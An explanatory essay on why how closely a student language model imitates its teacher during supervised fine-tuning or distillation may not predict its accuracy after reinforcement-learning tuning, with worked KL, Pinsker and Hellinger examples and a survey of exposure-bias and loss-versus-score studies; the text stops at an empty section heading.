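# The mismatch between imitating a teacher and the metric a model is later tuned for

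## The two training stages and the reasoning that links them

Developers often train a language model, the student, in two stages. In the imitation stage, the student learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher, usually a larger model and sometimes a human expert. This stage minimises an imitation loss, which measures how badly the student predicts the teacher's text. In the tuning stage, further training raises the target metric, the score the developers care about, such as the share of mathematics problems the student solves. The imitation loss does not measure the target metric, but developers still tend to treat good imitation as a sign that the finished model will be good too.

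Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, describe the two-stage recipe as the industry standard for models that reason step by step, and *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes it similarly. Frontier laboratories also routinely train smaller, cheaper versions of their own models on the outputs of the large ones, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

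In a typical case, a developer has a large model that is good at mathematics but expensive to run, and a cheaper small model that is not very good at it. The large model writes a worked solution to each of many thousands of problems, and the small model trains on those solutions. The small model then attempts problems itself, several times each. A checker compares each final answer with the known one, and reinforcement learning makes the successful attempts more likely.

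*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Nvidia, did this with a seven-billion-parameter student. The teacher, DeepSeek's reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, answered 247,000 mathematics prompts and 136,000 programming prompts. The largest training set held 2.2 million responses.

### Imitating the teacher

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It generates text by sampling a token from those probabilities, appending it, and repeating. Reinforcement learning researchers call such a model a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Here the action is the next token, and the state is the problem plus the text generated so far.

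The usual imitation stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which means next-token training on a fixed set of example responses. For a problem x and a teacher's solution made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss is the next-token cross-entropy:

loss = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability the student assigns to the demonstrated token. A token assigned 90% adds about 0.11 to the loss, and one assigned 1% adds about 4.6. In a run that *What Broke & Why* (2026) presents as healthy, the loss fell from 1.286 to 0.307. If that loss is a per-token average, the typical (geometric mean) probability of the demonstrated token rose from about 28% to about 74%.

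Reasoning models train on worked solutions, although the examples could in principle be bare answers. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) illustrates the difference with the equation 2x + 5 = 13, where the student could train on "x = 4" or on a solution that starts by subtracting 5 from both sides. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defines the response as a long rationale followed by the final answer. The answer may be only a few tokens out of thousands, and the standard loss gives them no extra weight, although the target metric depends on them alone.

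Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In hard distillation, the student trains on text the teacher generated. In soft distillation, it trains on the teacher's full probabilities for the next token, including the tokens the teacher did not pick. Hard distillation needs only the text, so it works even without access to the teacher's inner workings.

To measure how far apart the two models are, researchers mostly use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which has two directions. With q for the teacher's probabilities and p for the student's:

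forward KL = Σ q log(q / p)

reverse KL = Σ p log(p / q)

Forward KL averages over what the teacher would write, while reverse KL averages over what the student would write. To see how much the direction matters, suppose the teacher opens its solution to 2x + 5 = 13 with one of three words. "Subtract" and "Divide" both lead to the answer, but "Add" begins a mistake.

| | "Subtract" | "Divide" | "Add" | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
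|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow student | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.57 | 0.62 |
| Diffuse student | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.78 |

The diffuse student is much closer to the teacher by forward KL because it keeps both of the teacher's good openings, while the narrow student is closer by reverse KL because it almost never writes something the teacher would avoid. The ordinary imitation loss ranks the two as forward KL does, so the diffuse student scores better even though it starts three solutions in ten with a slip. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains that cross-entropy against the teacher's probabilities equals forward KL plus the teacher's own entropy, which the student cannot change. *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) gives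 the matching result for sampled text, that SFT also minimises forward KL on average.

### Tuning on the score

The tuning stage does not use the teacher. The student samples complete responses, called rollouts, from its own probabilities, and each rollout receives a reward. For mathematics, the reward is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

The most popular algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The student generates a group of rollouts for the same problem, and the algorithm computes a weight for each by subtracting the group's average reward from the rollout's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Every token in a rollout gets that rollout's weight, so training raises the probability of tokens in above-average rollouts and lowers it in below-average ones. For example, if two of eight rollouts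 are correct, the average reward is 0.25, each correct rollout gets a weight of about +1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and the student learns nothing from the problem. Liu and colleagues used groups of 8 or 16 rollouts, while *DeepSeekMath* used 64.

Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled responses is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, the target metric in the running case. Larger values of k also capture solutions that the student can find but rarely does. If a student solves a problem in 5% of its attempts, its Pass@1 on that problem is 5%, but 64 attempts include at least one correct response about 96% of the time. This gap matters because GRPO can only reinforce successes that appear among the rollouts.

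### Where the recipe came from

SFT on a teacher's solutions is behaviour cloning with tokens as the actions. Roboticists used behaviour cloning long before language models existed. They record what an expert does in each situation, then train a model to predict the action from the situation. One of the earliest successes described in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) is ALVINN, a self-driving system that Pomerleau built at Carnegie Mellon University in 1988.

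Distillation arose from a more practical concern, that large models take a lot of computation to run. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Hinton, Vinyals and Dean built on earlier work by Rich Caruana and trained small networks to match a large network's probabilities. On handwritten digits, the large network made 67 test errors. A smaller network made 146 when trained alone and 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's outputs.

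The speech-recognition experiment in the same paper contains an early example of the mismatch. Averaging ten models raised accuracy on single frames of sound from 58.9% to 61.1%, and one distilled model kept most of that gain, at 60.8%. But the word error rate, which a user would notice, fell only from 10.9% to 10.7%. Hinton and colleagues attributed this small improvement to the mismatch between the training objective and the final one.

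Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, carried the idea over to generated text. Their first version, for machine translation, trained the student to match the teacher's probabilities word by word. In their simpler sequence-level version, a trained teacher translated the whole training set, and the student was trained on those translations with the ordinary loss. This worked even though the one translation they kept per German–English sentence held on average only 1.3% of the teacher's probability. Their best student ran ten times faster than the teacher with little loss in quality. The worked solutions in the running case are the same kind of data as these translations.

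AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, combined imitation with reinforcement learning. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) first trained a network on 30 million positions to predict human experts' moves, which it did correctly 57% of the time. Small gains in prediction accuracy went with large gains in playing strength, the kind of result that encourages people to trust an imitation score. The network then played against earlier versions of itself, with a reward for winning. Silver and colleagues wrote that this second stage replaced the goal of predicting moves with the correct goal of winning. The tuned network beat the imitation network in more than 80% of their games, but the imitation network was more useful in the full program, which also used lookahead search. Silver and colleagues presumed that this was because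 humans consider a diverse set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning settles on the single best one.

Language model training later adopted this pattern. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model first goes through SFT on demonstrations, then trains on a reward from a second network that predicts which responses people prefer. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) describes the shift from this method to rewards that a program can check, as in mathematics and coding. Tiapkin and colleagues describe a version in which the teacher is a model and distillation comes just before the feedback stage.

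The two stages no longer always come in this order. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes how several laboratories now train separate specialist models by reinforcement learning, then distil them into one student by having the specialists score text the student writes (on-policy distillation).

### Why developers imitate first

Imitation gives far more feedback per example than reinforcement learning. A solution of 2,000 tokens contains 2,000 separate corrections, whereas a rollout of the same length gets a single number that does not show which step went wrong. Imitation is also more stable, because the teacher's text stays fixed while the student changes. *What Broke & Why* therefore recommends SFT as a quick test of the whole training system. A fault in the data or code shows up quickly in a loss curve that should fall smoothly, whereas in reinforcement learning,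 noise could obscure it for hundreds of steps.

Reinforcement learning also takes a lot of compute, because it has to generate fresh rollouts throughout training, and for a weak student most of them fail. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) collects two comparisons between small models trained only to imitate a stronger teacher and counterparts trained only with reinforcement learning. In DeepSeek's comparison, the imitating model averaged 71.55 across benchmarks and the reinforcement learning model averaged 58.45. In Mistral's, the gap was much smaller, with 60.71 for the imitating model and 58.91 for the other.

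Sources disagree on whether SFT teaches a model only the form of a good answer or also how to solve problems. *What Broke & Why* holds that SFT teaches the form, which makes attempts well-formed enough to grade, as reinforcement learning requires, and that a clean loss curve proves only that the model can imitate. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* similarly holds that worked solutions draw out abilities the model already had. Yu and colleagues write that training on long solutions also makes the model absorb the mechanics of problem-solving. DeepSeek's 13-point gap is hard to explain by formatting alone, but it does not settle which account is right.

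### Four premises

None of this settles how far to push the imitation stage, or how to choose between two students that have both been through it. The common answer is to prefer the better imitator. Written out, the reasoning behind that answer has four premises:

1. A student close to the teacher scores about as well as the teacher on the target metric.
2. A low next-token loss makes the student close to the teacher.
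3. The teacher is the right thing for this student to copy.
4. The student that scores higher before tuning scores higher after it.

The first two would be trivial if imitation were perfect, because a student that matched the teacher's probabilities everywhere would be the same policy and get the same score. Real students don't match the teacher perfectly, so a developer comparing two of them needs the stronger claim that the one with the lower loss is closer to the teacher in the respects that affect the score.

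The first premise must connect two different kinds of quantity, since a divergence averages over everything a model might write, while the target metric depends only on whether the answer is right. The second must account for a difference between training and use. SFT measures the student's predictions on text the teacher wrote, but in use, as Song and Zheng point out, the student continues from its own earlier tokens, including its mistakes.

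Whether the teacher is worth copying is a separate question. Tiapkin and colleagues stress that a teacher only approximates the responses developers want. A small student may also be unable to reproduce what a large teacher does, so a different teacher might suit it better.

The fourth premise is the most visibly built into how companies work. Kang and colleagues report that separate teams often run SFT and reinforcement learning, each with its own measure of success, on the assumption that the best model from the first stage is the best starting point for the second. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise describes SFT as a stage that developers often optimise in isolation. Liu and colleagues tested the assumption experimentally.

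Each premise could be true even if the others are false, so each needs its own test. The first test is of what we can infer about a model's score from how closely it matches its teacher.

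## What closeness to the teacher implies about the target metric

A mathematical guarantee supports the first premise, that a student close to the teacher scores about as well as the teacher. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, give it for any score between 0 and 1, such as the correctness of a proof or a piece of code:

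student's expected score ≥ teacher's expected score − H

Here H is the Hellinger distance between the two models' distributions over whole responses. If the teacher writes the complete response y with probability q(y), and the student writes it with probability p(y), then

H² = Σ (√p(y) − √q(y))²

with the sum running over all possible responses. The distance is 0 for identical models and √2 for models that never write the same response.

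To score worse than the teacher, a student has to move probability from good responses to bad ones, and a small Hellinger distance limits how much it can have moved in total. A student that moves 5% of the probability loses at most 5 points. The same reasoning gives a bound in terms of KL divergence, through a textbook result called Pinsker's inequality:

|student's score − teacher's score| ≤ √(KL / 2)

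The bound holds for both forward and reverse KL, measured in nats (using natural logarithms). For example, a KL of 0.02 nats keeps the student within 10 points of the teacher.

### Three students and one teacher

Suppose the teacher has only three responses to a problem. It answers correctly in wording A 45% of the time, correctly in wording B 45% of the time, and wrongly 10% of the time. Student X almost never uses wording B but makes no more mistakes than the teacher. Student Y uses the two wordings equally often but makes three times as many mistakes. A third student always answers correctly in wording A.

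| | Wording A | Wording B | Wrong | Accuracy | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 90% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Student X | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 90% | 1.41 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Student Y | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 70% | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| A-only student | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% | infinite | 0.80 | 0.81 |

All three measures put the students in exactly the reverse order of their accuracy. Switching from forward to reverse KL doesn't help.

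These results are consistent with the guarantee. For Y, Pinsker's inequality allows a gap of at most √(0.116 / 2), or about 0.24, so Y must be right at least 66% of the time. It is right 70% of the time. The Hellinger bound gives a floor of 64%. Some textbooks halve H², which would raise that floor to 72%, above Y's actual accuracy, so the guarantee needs the unhalved version. For X, the Pinsker floor is only 6%, although X is right 90% of the time.

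The score changes only when probability moves between right and wrong answers. Y moved 0.20 of its probability from right answers to wrong ones, so its score fell. X moved 0.44, but only from one right answer to another, so its score did not change.

This is why the bounds can't rank students. Pinsker's inequality places student Y between 66% and 100% and student X between 6% and 100%, and these ranges overlap. Lowering the KL is still useful because it raises the worst case.

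The guarantee is also relative to the teacher and not to the best possible score. In the example, no student can reach 100% without an infinite forward KL, even one that splits its answers evenly between A and B, because it would have to stop making the mistakes that the teacher makes 10% of the time. (A real language model never gives a response a probability of exactly zero, so its KL would be finite, but it could still be very large.)

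### Long responses

KL adds up over the thousands of tokens in a real response. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) write the KL for a whole response as the sum of the KLs at each token, averaged over the text the teacher would write.

A KL divergence of 0.01 nats at one token is tiny. If the teacher chooses between "so" and "thus" with equal probability and the student chooses "so" 57% of the time, the KL is about 0.01. Over 2,000 tokens, though, 0.01 nats per token adds up to 20 nats. Pinsker's inequality then allows the student's score to differ from the teacher's by up to 3.2, which is no constraint because scores between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1. The bound stops being useful at 2 nats, which this student reaches after 200 tokens. For the bound to guarantee a score within 0.1 of the teacher's over 2,000 tokens, the student's KL could average at most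 0.00001 nats per token.

Developers often can't calculate the KL because they have only the teacher's text. They can calculate the cross-entropy loss, but it includes the teacher's own entropy, so it gives only an upper limit on the KL. If the final loss of 0.307 in the healthy run from the previous section is a per-token average, that limit is 614 nats over 2,000 tokens.

A student whose KL from the teacher totals 20 nats isn't necessarily bad, since the whole total could come from harmless choices, such as "so" or "thus". In a graph-reasoning task, Chen and colleagues found that the final KL grew in proportion to response length, while repeated sampling still found correct answers. In the same kind of task, they found that KL kept improving during training while Pass@k sometimes got worse, a sign that the student was losing coverage of good responses. The Hellinger distance doesn't grow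 with response length in some settings, but Rohatgi and colleagues show that it can when the student is unable to reproduce the teacher.

Dividing the loss by the number of tokens gives a more manageable figure, but it obscures errors on the few tokens that decide the answer. Suppose a 2,000-token solution depends on one number. If a student gives the correct number a probability of 1% instead of 99%, its total loss rises by 4.6 nats, but its average loss rises by only 0.0023. Lowering the loss on each of the remaining tokens by 0.01 nats would reduce the average by about four times as much. The student could therefore go from almost always getting this number right to almost always getting it wrong while its loss improved.

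Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, prove a version of this for a simple task, copying a string of zeros and ones. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so it ranks models in the same order. If a model of a common type copies some very long string confidently and correctly, there must be another string that it copies wrongly with almost the same perplexity. The proof flips one bit of the long string. This alters the input so little that the model's predictions barely change, so it still writes out the original string and gets one bit wrong. The loss on that bit, averaged over the whole string, shrinks towards zero as the string gets longer. In tests on a small model and on Google's Gemma 3 4B, the probability of correctly copying a row of zeros ending in a one fell sharply as the row grew, while the perplexity for that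 row approached the perplexity for a row of zeros alone.

Confidence is another cause besides averaging, because confident mistakes raise the loss sharply. A model that answers yes-or-no questions with 80% accuracy, and always gives its answer a probability of 80%, has a loss of 0.50. A second model that is 85% accurate but always 99% confident has a loss of 0.70. By the formula that Veličković and colleagues derive, the second model would need about 89% accuracy to match the first model's loss.

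In one experiment, a model was trained to say whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones, and its loss was compared with its accuracy throughout training. On strings of up to 16 bits, the lengths it trained on, lower loss went closely with higher accuracy (a correlation of −0.94). On 128-bit strings the correlation was positive, and the most accurate checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) had one of the highest losses.

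### Overfitting and poor optimisation

Overfitting and poor optimisation can also cause a mismatch between loss and score, but they are different problems. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones, which developers detect by measuring the loss on held-out examples. With poor optimisation, training ends before the model reaches the lowest loss it could achieve. Neither happens in the example of X and Y. Their KLs are exact, so a developer who measured the loss on unlimited fresh responses from the teacher would still pick Y. Better optimisation would remove the problem only if it made the student match the teacher exactly. Otherwise, the score depends on which errors remain.

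In real training the problems can be hard to tell apart. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained the open model Olmo3-7B on long reasoning responses written by stronger models. They fixed the number of training updates at 51,200 and varied how many times they repeated each response. One pass over 51,200 responses gave an average accuracy of 17% on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, while 32 passes over 1,600 responses gave 39%. With more passes, the training loss approached zero and the loss on held-out responses rose substantially, which usually indicates overfitting, yet the student kept getting better at solving problems it had never seen.

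Part of the explanation is that many responses reached the length limit before they were finished, which left no final answer to grade. Students trained with a single pass finished 24% of their responses within the limit, against about 89% after 32 passes. The token that ends a response is one among thousands, so it barely affects the average loss. Kopiczko and colleagues don't claim to have found the full cause.

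A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, did overfit in the ordinary sense. Its accuracy peaked at 29.1% after 8 passes and fell to 12.4% after 128. A developer could not have predicted from the held-out loss that Olmo3-7B would hold its gains over so many passes and Qwen3-4B would not, because the difference showed only in accuracy on new problems.

Models with equal accuracy can respond differently to later tuning. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, Sheikh (2026) compared a model trained on a few hundred solutions about eight times each with one trained on many more solutions once each. Both solved about 95% of held-out problems. After one pass of ordinary instruction tuning unrelated to reasoning, the first model's accuracy fell to 86.0% and the second's did not change.

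### The case of machine translation

Machine translation researchers studied the gap between loss and quality before current reasoning models existed. Their usual target metric was BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with human translations of the same sentence.

Lee, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Discrepancy between Density Estimation and Sequence Generation*, compared BLEU with likelihood, the probability a model gives to the human translations. Higher likelihood means lower loss. Among Transformers that generate one token at a time, likelihood and BLEU gave the same ranking on every language pair they tried. Across the checkpoints of one such model, the correlation between the two was 0.93.

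Across different kinds of model, higher likelihood no longer went with higher BLEU. The model with the best likelihood for English-to-German translation was one that produces all the words in parallel. Its log-likelihood was −1.23, compared with −1.35 for the largest Transformer, but its BLEU score was 18.6, compared with the Transformer's 29.4.

Lee and colleagues also trained the models on a teacher's translations, and the correlation for the mid-sized Transformer reversed, from 0.93 to −0.76. They still measured likelihood on the human translations, so they weren't measuring the student's imitation loss. But the reversal shows that the choice of text for measuring loss can matter a great deal.

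Translation systems usually look for the most probable translation with beam search, which extends a small set of promising partial translations word by word and may miss the most probable one. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) compares beam search with an exact search that always finds the most probable translation. On 2,169 English sentences, the exact search scored 2.1 BLEU, compared with 30.3 for beam search. The most probable translation was empty for 51.8% of the sentences.

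This can happen because every extra word lowers a translation's probability. If each word of a 20-word translation has a probability of 80%, the full translation has a probability of about 1.2%. A model that gives a 2% probability to stopping immediately therefore ranks the empty translation higher. When Stahlberg and Byrne restricted exact search to translations as long as beam search's, both methods scored 37.0 on the part of the test set they could process, so the drop in score came almost entirely from length.

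*Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey, calls this a model error, in which the model gives the worse translation a higher probability. In a search error, the system misses the most probable translation. The survey also shows that BLEU peaks when beam search keeps 10 candidates and falls when it searches more thoroughly by keeping more.

The Hellinger and Pinsker bounds don't rule this out, because they apply only to responses sampled from the model. In the 20-word example, a sampled translation would be empty 2% of the time, while a perfect search would return an empty one every time. The score therefore depends on how a developer generates responses as well as on the model's probabilities.

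### Loss and task scores in language models

Evidence on modern language models is mixed. Most of it comes from pretraining, the initial training on large collections of text, where the loss measures how well a model predicts that text rather than a teacher's outputs.

The strongest evidence for trusting the loss comes from *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025), which analysed more than 6,000 checkpoints. Models trained on the same data to the same loss performed similarly on later tasks, even when their sizes or architectures were very different. Changing the training data substantially shifted the relationship between loss and task performance. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) likewise finds that models of different sizes, with different ways of stretching limited data, all fall on one curve of loss against task performance. *Small-Scale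 Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) calls this pattern the perplexity-capability correspondence and relies on it to draw conclusions from small models. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) also treats loss as a good proxy for the task scores of distilled students, although most of them scored close to random on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

Some of this agreement depends on how researchers measure performance. Mayilvahanan and colleagues use the loss on the correct answer instead of accuracy. Their curve fits one model well on a science test even though that model never does better than guessing. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* also uses this loss for mathematics and coding, where its models' accuracy was near random, but it also finds the single curve for accuracy on five easier tasks. Showing that one loss predicts another is useful, but it is a weaker result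 than showing that loss predicts the share of problems a model solves.

Studies of individual tasks find a less regular relationship. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from earlier work and found only 18 where performance improved smoothly and predictably as pretraining loss fell. On the others, performance was noisy, stayed flat, jumped suddenly, rose and fell, or got worse. Measuring the loss on code instead of web text could also reverse which of two training datasets looked better.

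Even when models are trained on the same data, the one with the lower loss doesn't always perform better on tasks. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) compares a wide 64-layer model with a narrow 256-layer one, both trained on the same 250 billion tokens. The wide model had a significantly lower training loss but did slightly worse on tasks. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) varies only weight decay, a training setting that keeps a model's parameters small. The value that gave the lowest pretraining loss did not always give the best reasoning accuracy after fine-tuning.

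These findings are easier to reconcile if loss reliably separates models only when they are far apart. Mayilvahanan and colleagues included checkpoints from throughout training, with a wide range of losses. Lourie, Hu and Cho describe a reading-comprehension task on which the trend vanished among models with similar losses and emerged more clearly among models with a wider range. A developer choosing between two finished students is usually comparing models with similar losses, where loss is least reliable.

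*On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) is one of a few studies that test likeness to a teacher directly. It distilled Qwen and Llama students and measured how often their answers matched the teacher's and how much the wording of their reasoning overlapped with the teacher's. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, overlap in wording had a correlation of 0.01 with student performance. Matching answers had a correlation of −0.33, which was not statistically significant. This is only indirect evidence about KL, which the paper did not measure. The correlations also seem to concern the improvement from distillation, not the final score, so they may partly reflect how little the larger students had left to gain.

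*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports the opposite, a strong positive correlation between agreement with the teacher and improvement, including on small datasets. An earlier study of image classifiers, *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), suggests when to expect each result. Closer agreement went with better accuracy when the teacher was a large ensemble, far more accurate than the student. But a student that was the same kind of network as its teacher could generalise better because it failed to match the teacher. A weak student that moves towards a much better teacher mostly replaces wrong answers with right ones. Once the two are about equally good, more of their differences are in wording or are mistakes that only the teacher makes.

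## How small prediction errors build up in generated text

Training measures next-token loss on the teacher's text, but the student later has to continue its own. The second premise is that a low loss still makes the student close to the teacher. Suppose the student opens a solution to 2x + 5 = 13 by adding 5 to both sides. The teacher would rarely write that line, so training gave the student little practice at continuing from it. Researchers call this difference between training and use exposure bias. One mistake may make the next more likely, because each one takes the text further from the training data.

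### The classical bound

The same problem arises in robotics. A car trained by behaviour cloning learns mostly from examples in the middle of the lane, because that is where the expert drives. A small steering error moves it towards the edge, where it has few training examples, so its next error tends to be larger.

Ross and Bagnell worked out in 2010 how much these errors can build up. Suppose the student takes a wrong action in a fraction ε of the situations the expert gets into, and loses one point for each wrong step. If the student always recovers immediately, it loses about Tε points over T steps. If it never recovers from a mistake, an early mistake loses it nearly T points, and the total loss can grow with T²ε. With an error rate of 0.1% and 100 steps, Tε is 0.1 points and T²ε is 10. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) note in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that a problem with only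 three states can produce this quadratic growth.

The bound on lost reward grows with the square of the length when every step carries its own penalty. A mathematics rollout instead gets a single reward between 0 and 1, so a student that goes wrong early loses no more than one that goes wrong late. The general bound multiplies the range of the total reward by the number of steps and the error rate, so here it grows only in proportion to length. Even so, with an error rate of 0.1%, the bound reaches the largest possible loss at 1,000 tokens and is uninformative for longer outputs.

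*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced DAgger, a method that collects expert corrections for the situations a student's own actions lead to. The expert gives the action it would have taken in each situation, and the student trains on these corrections along with the earlier data. In tests on a 3D racing game and Super Mario Bros., DAgger did better than previous methods.

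DAgger's guarantee depends on how much a single wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over straight afterwards. For a car on an open road, it adds little, and the total loss grows only linearly with the number of steps. Next to a cliff, one wrong action can ruin the rest of the run, so the total loss can again grow quadratically. Written solutions are usually more like the open road, since a good teacher can spot and correct a wrong line before the final answer.

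### The argument from a 1% error rate

In a popular version of the argument, if each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 200-token response has a 0.99²⁰⁰ chance, or about 13%, of containing no wrong tokens. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) uses these numbers to illustrate a criticism that Yann LeCun and others have made of language models. At 2,000 tokens, the chance falls to about two in a billion, so a model would almost never finish a long worked solution without an error.

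The arithmetic is right, but it counts any departure from one correct response as an error, even a harmless change of wording.

It also assumes that the error rate is the same everywhere. Suppose the student gets 10% of tokens wrong on one problem in ten and none wrong on the other nine. Its average error rate is still 1% per token, but 90% of its responses contain no errors.

Finally, it assumes that the student never repairs an error. If the student makes an error on 1% of tokens but later fixes 95% of those errors, a 200-token response has about a 90% chance of ending with no unfixed errors. At 2,000 tokens, the chance is 37%. Repair therefore allows much longer responses, but for accuracy to hold up at any length, the rate of unrepaired errors has to fall as responses get longer. A student that solves 90% of problems in 2,000 tokens each can make a fatal error on only about one token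 in 19,000.

Bachmann and Nagarajan add that errors of this kind may not reflect a failure to learn. If the student predicts well at each step, a separate program that checks its work and backtracks could still use it to find a good solution.

### Measurements in language models

Two studies measured exposure bias directly and came to opposite conclusions.

In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) reasoned that if exposure bias is serious, a model should write much better when it continues real text than when it continues its own. They trained a 16-layer Transformer on Wikipedia articles and compared its continuations of both kinds of text, using BLEU and other automatic scores. With 20 to 60 tokens of preceding text, the BLEU score after real text was between 0.998 and 1.003 times the score after the model's own text, with no clear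 upward trend as the preceding text got longer. Continuations of real text scored 6% to 10% higher than continuations of real text with its words shuffled, but the model still wrote fairly good sentences after the shuffled text. The team calls this self-recovery and suggests that researchers may have overestimated exposure bias.

In *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) found that errors accumulate. They had a small GPT-2 model continue 20,000 Wikipedia passages, up to a length of 512 tokens. A second GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia, served as the teacher. At each token, they measured how far the first model's predictions were from the teacher's. They then compared the total with what it would have been if the first model predicted as well on its own text as on real text.

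| How the model chose each token | Extra error from its own text |
|---|---|
| Sampling at a higher temperature (more random) | 25% |
| Ordinary sampling | 39% |
| Always the most probable token | 61% |
| Beam search | 70% |

The model and its loss were the same in every row, so the differences come entirely from how the model generated text. When it always chose the most probable token, it sometimes wrote the same sentence over and over.

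Arora and colleagues describe the growth of the total error as near-quadratic, but the effect is modest. An extra 70% means 1.7 times the error expected without accumulation, whereas the worst case under the classical bound is hundreds of times that error at these lengths.

They also found that the loss was almost perfectly correlated with error on real text (0.9997) but much less with error on the model's own text (0.40). This fits the concern about the second premise, but the correlations compare different lengths of text from one model, so they don't show that the loss would rank two students wrongly.

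Part of the disagreement probably comes from the measures. BLEU gives high scores to plausible wording, so it would not detect a fluent sentence that is false. He and colleagues also compared next-word probabilities directly and found them only 1% or 2% further from the truth after the model's own text, but they used measures with an upper limit. Arora and colleagues' measure has no such limit, so a few tokens to which the student gave almost no probability can add a lot to the total. Both studies used small models that wrote open-ended prose, so neither shows how many mathematics problems a student would fail because of exposure bias.

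### When length does no harm

Foster and colleagues prove that ordinary next-token training can avoid the problem altogether. They assume that some setting of the student's parameters reproduces the teacher exactly, that the student uses the same parameters at every step (as language models do), and that the total reward has a fixed range, such as 0 to 1. For a teacher that always gives the same response to a given problem, they show that

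teacher's expected score − student's expected score ≤ 8 log(2N / δ) / n

Here n is the number of demonstrations, N is the number of possible students that training chooses between, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. With 10,000 solutions, a million possible students and a δ of 5%, the student scores within 1.4 points of the teacher. Length doesn't appear in the formula, so this is true whether the solutions have 20 tokens or 20,000. (A real network has infinitely many possible settings, so the theory replaces N with a measure of how flexible the network is.)

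The result depends on the logarithm in the loss. The log probabilities of the tokens add up to the log probability of the whole response, so training on the sum fits the student to whole responses. If the teacher always gives the same response to a given prompt, the student's first departure from it must follow text that matches the teacher's. If training makes such departures rare, the student rarely reaches unfamiliar text, so how badly it would do there matters little.

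This is consistent with the classical bound, which takes the error rate per step as given and multiplies it by the length. Foster and colleagues instead limit the chance of any departure in the whole response. If that chance stays the same as responses get longer, the error rate per step must fall.

Language models usually sample their responses, which weakens the guarantee. The gap then shrinks with the square root of the number of solutions, so halving it takes four times as many solutions instead of twice as many. Length still does not affect the gap if the range of the total reward is fixed.

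Under these assumptions, letting the student query the teacher may not help either. Foster and colleagues show that no imitation method, even one that uses queries, can improve on the guarantee for every problem by more than a constant factor. Queries can still help a lot on particular problems. In one example, the teacher's first move is very complicated, but a simple second move can make up for a bad first one. A student that only has demonstrations must learn the complicated move, while one that can ask the teacher about its own mistakes only has to learn the simple one.

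Foster and colleagues tested the theory on Walker2d, in which a simulated two-legged figure learns to walk, and on the Atari game Beamrider. They varied the length of a run from 50 to 500 steps and rescaled the rewards so that the expert always averaged 1. Each student had the same architecture as its expert, so it could represent the expert exactly. In Walker2d, run length barely affected how far students fell short of the expert. In Beamrider, students did slightly better on longer runs, perhaps because longer demonstrations contain more examples.

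In two other tests, students did worse as the tasks got longer. The effect was slight in a simple driving game but clear when a small transformer had to close a series of brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues attribute this to longer tasks requiring more complex experts. The size of the experts' weights, a rough measure of complexity, did increase with length, much more for the brackets than for the driving. This makes the explanation plausible, but the bracket task is also the one most like language modelling.

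### A shortcut that correct text teaches

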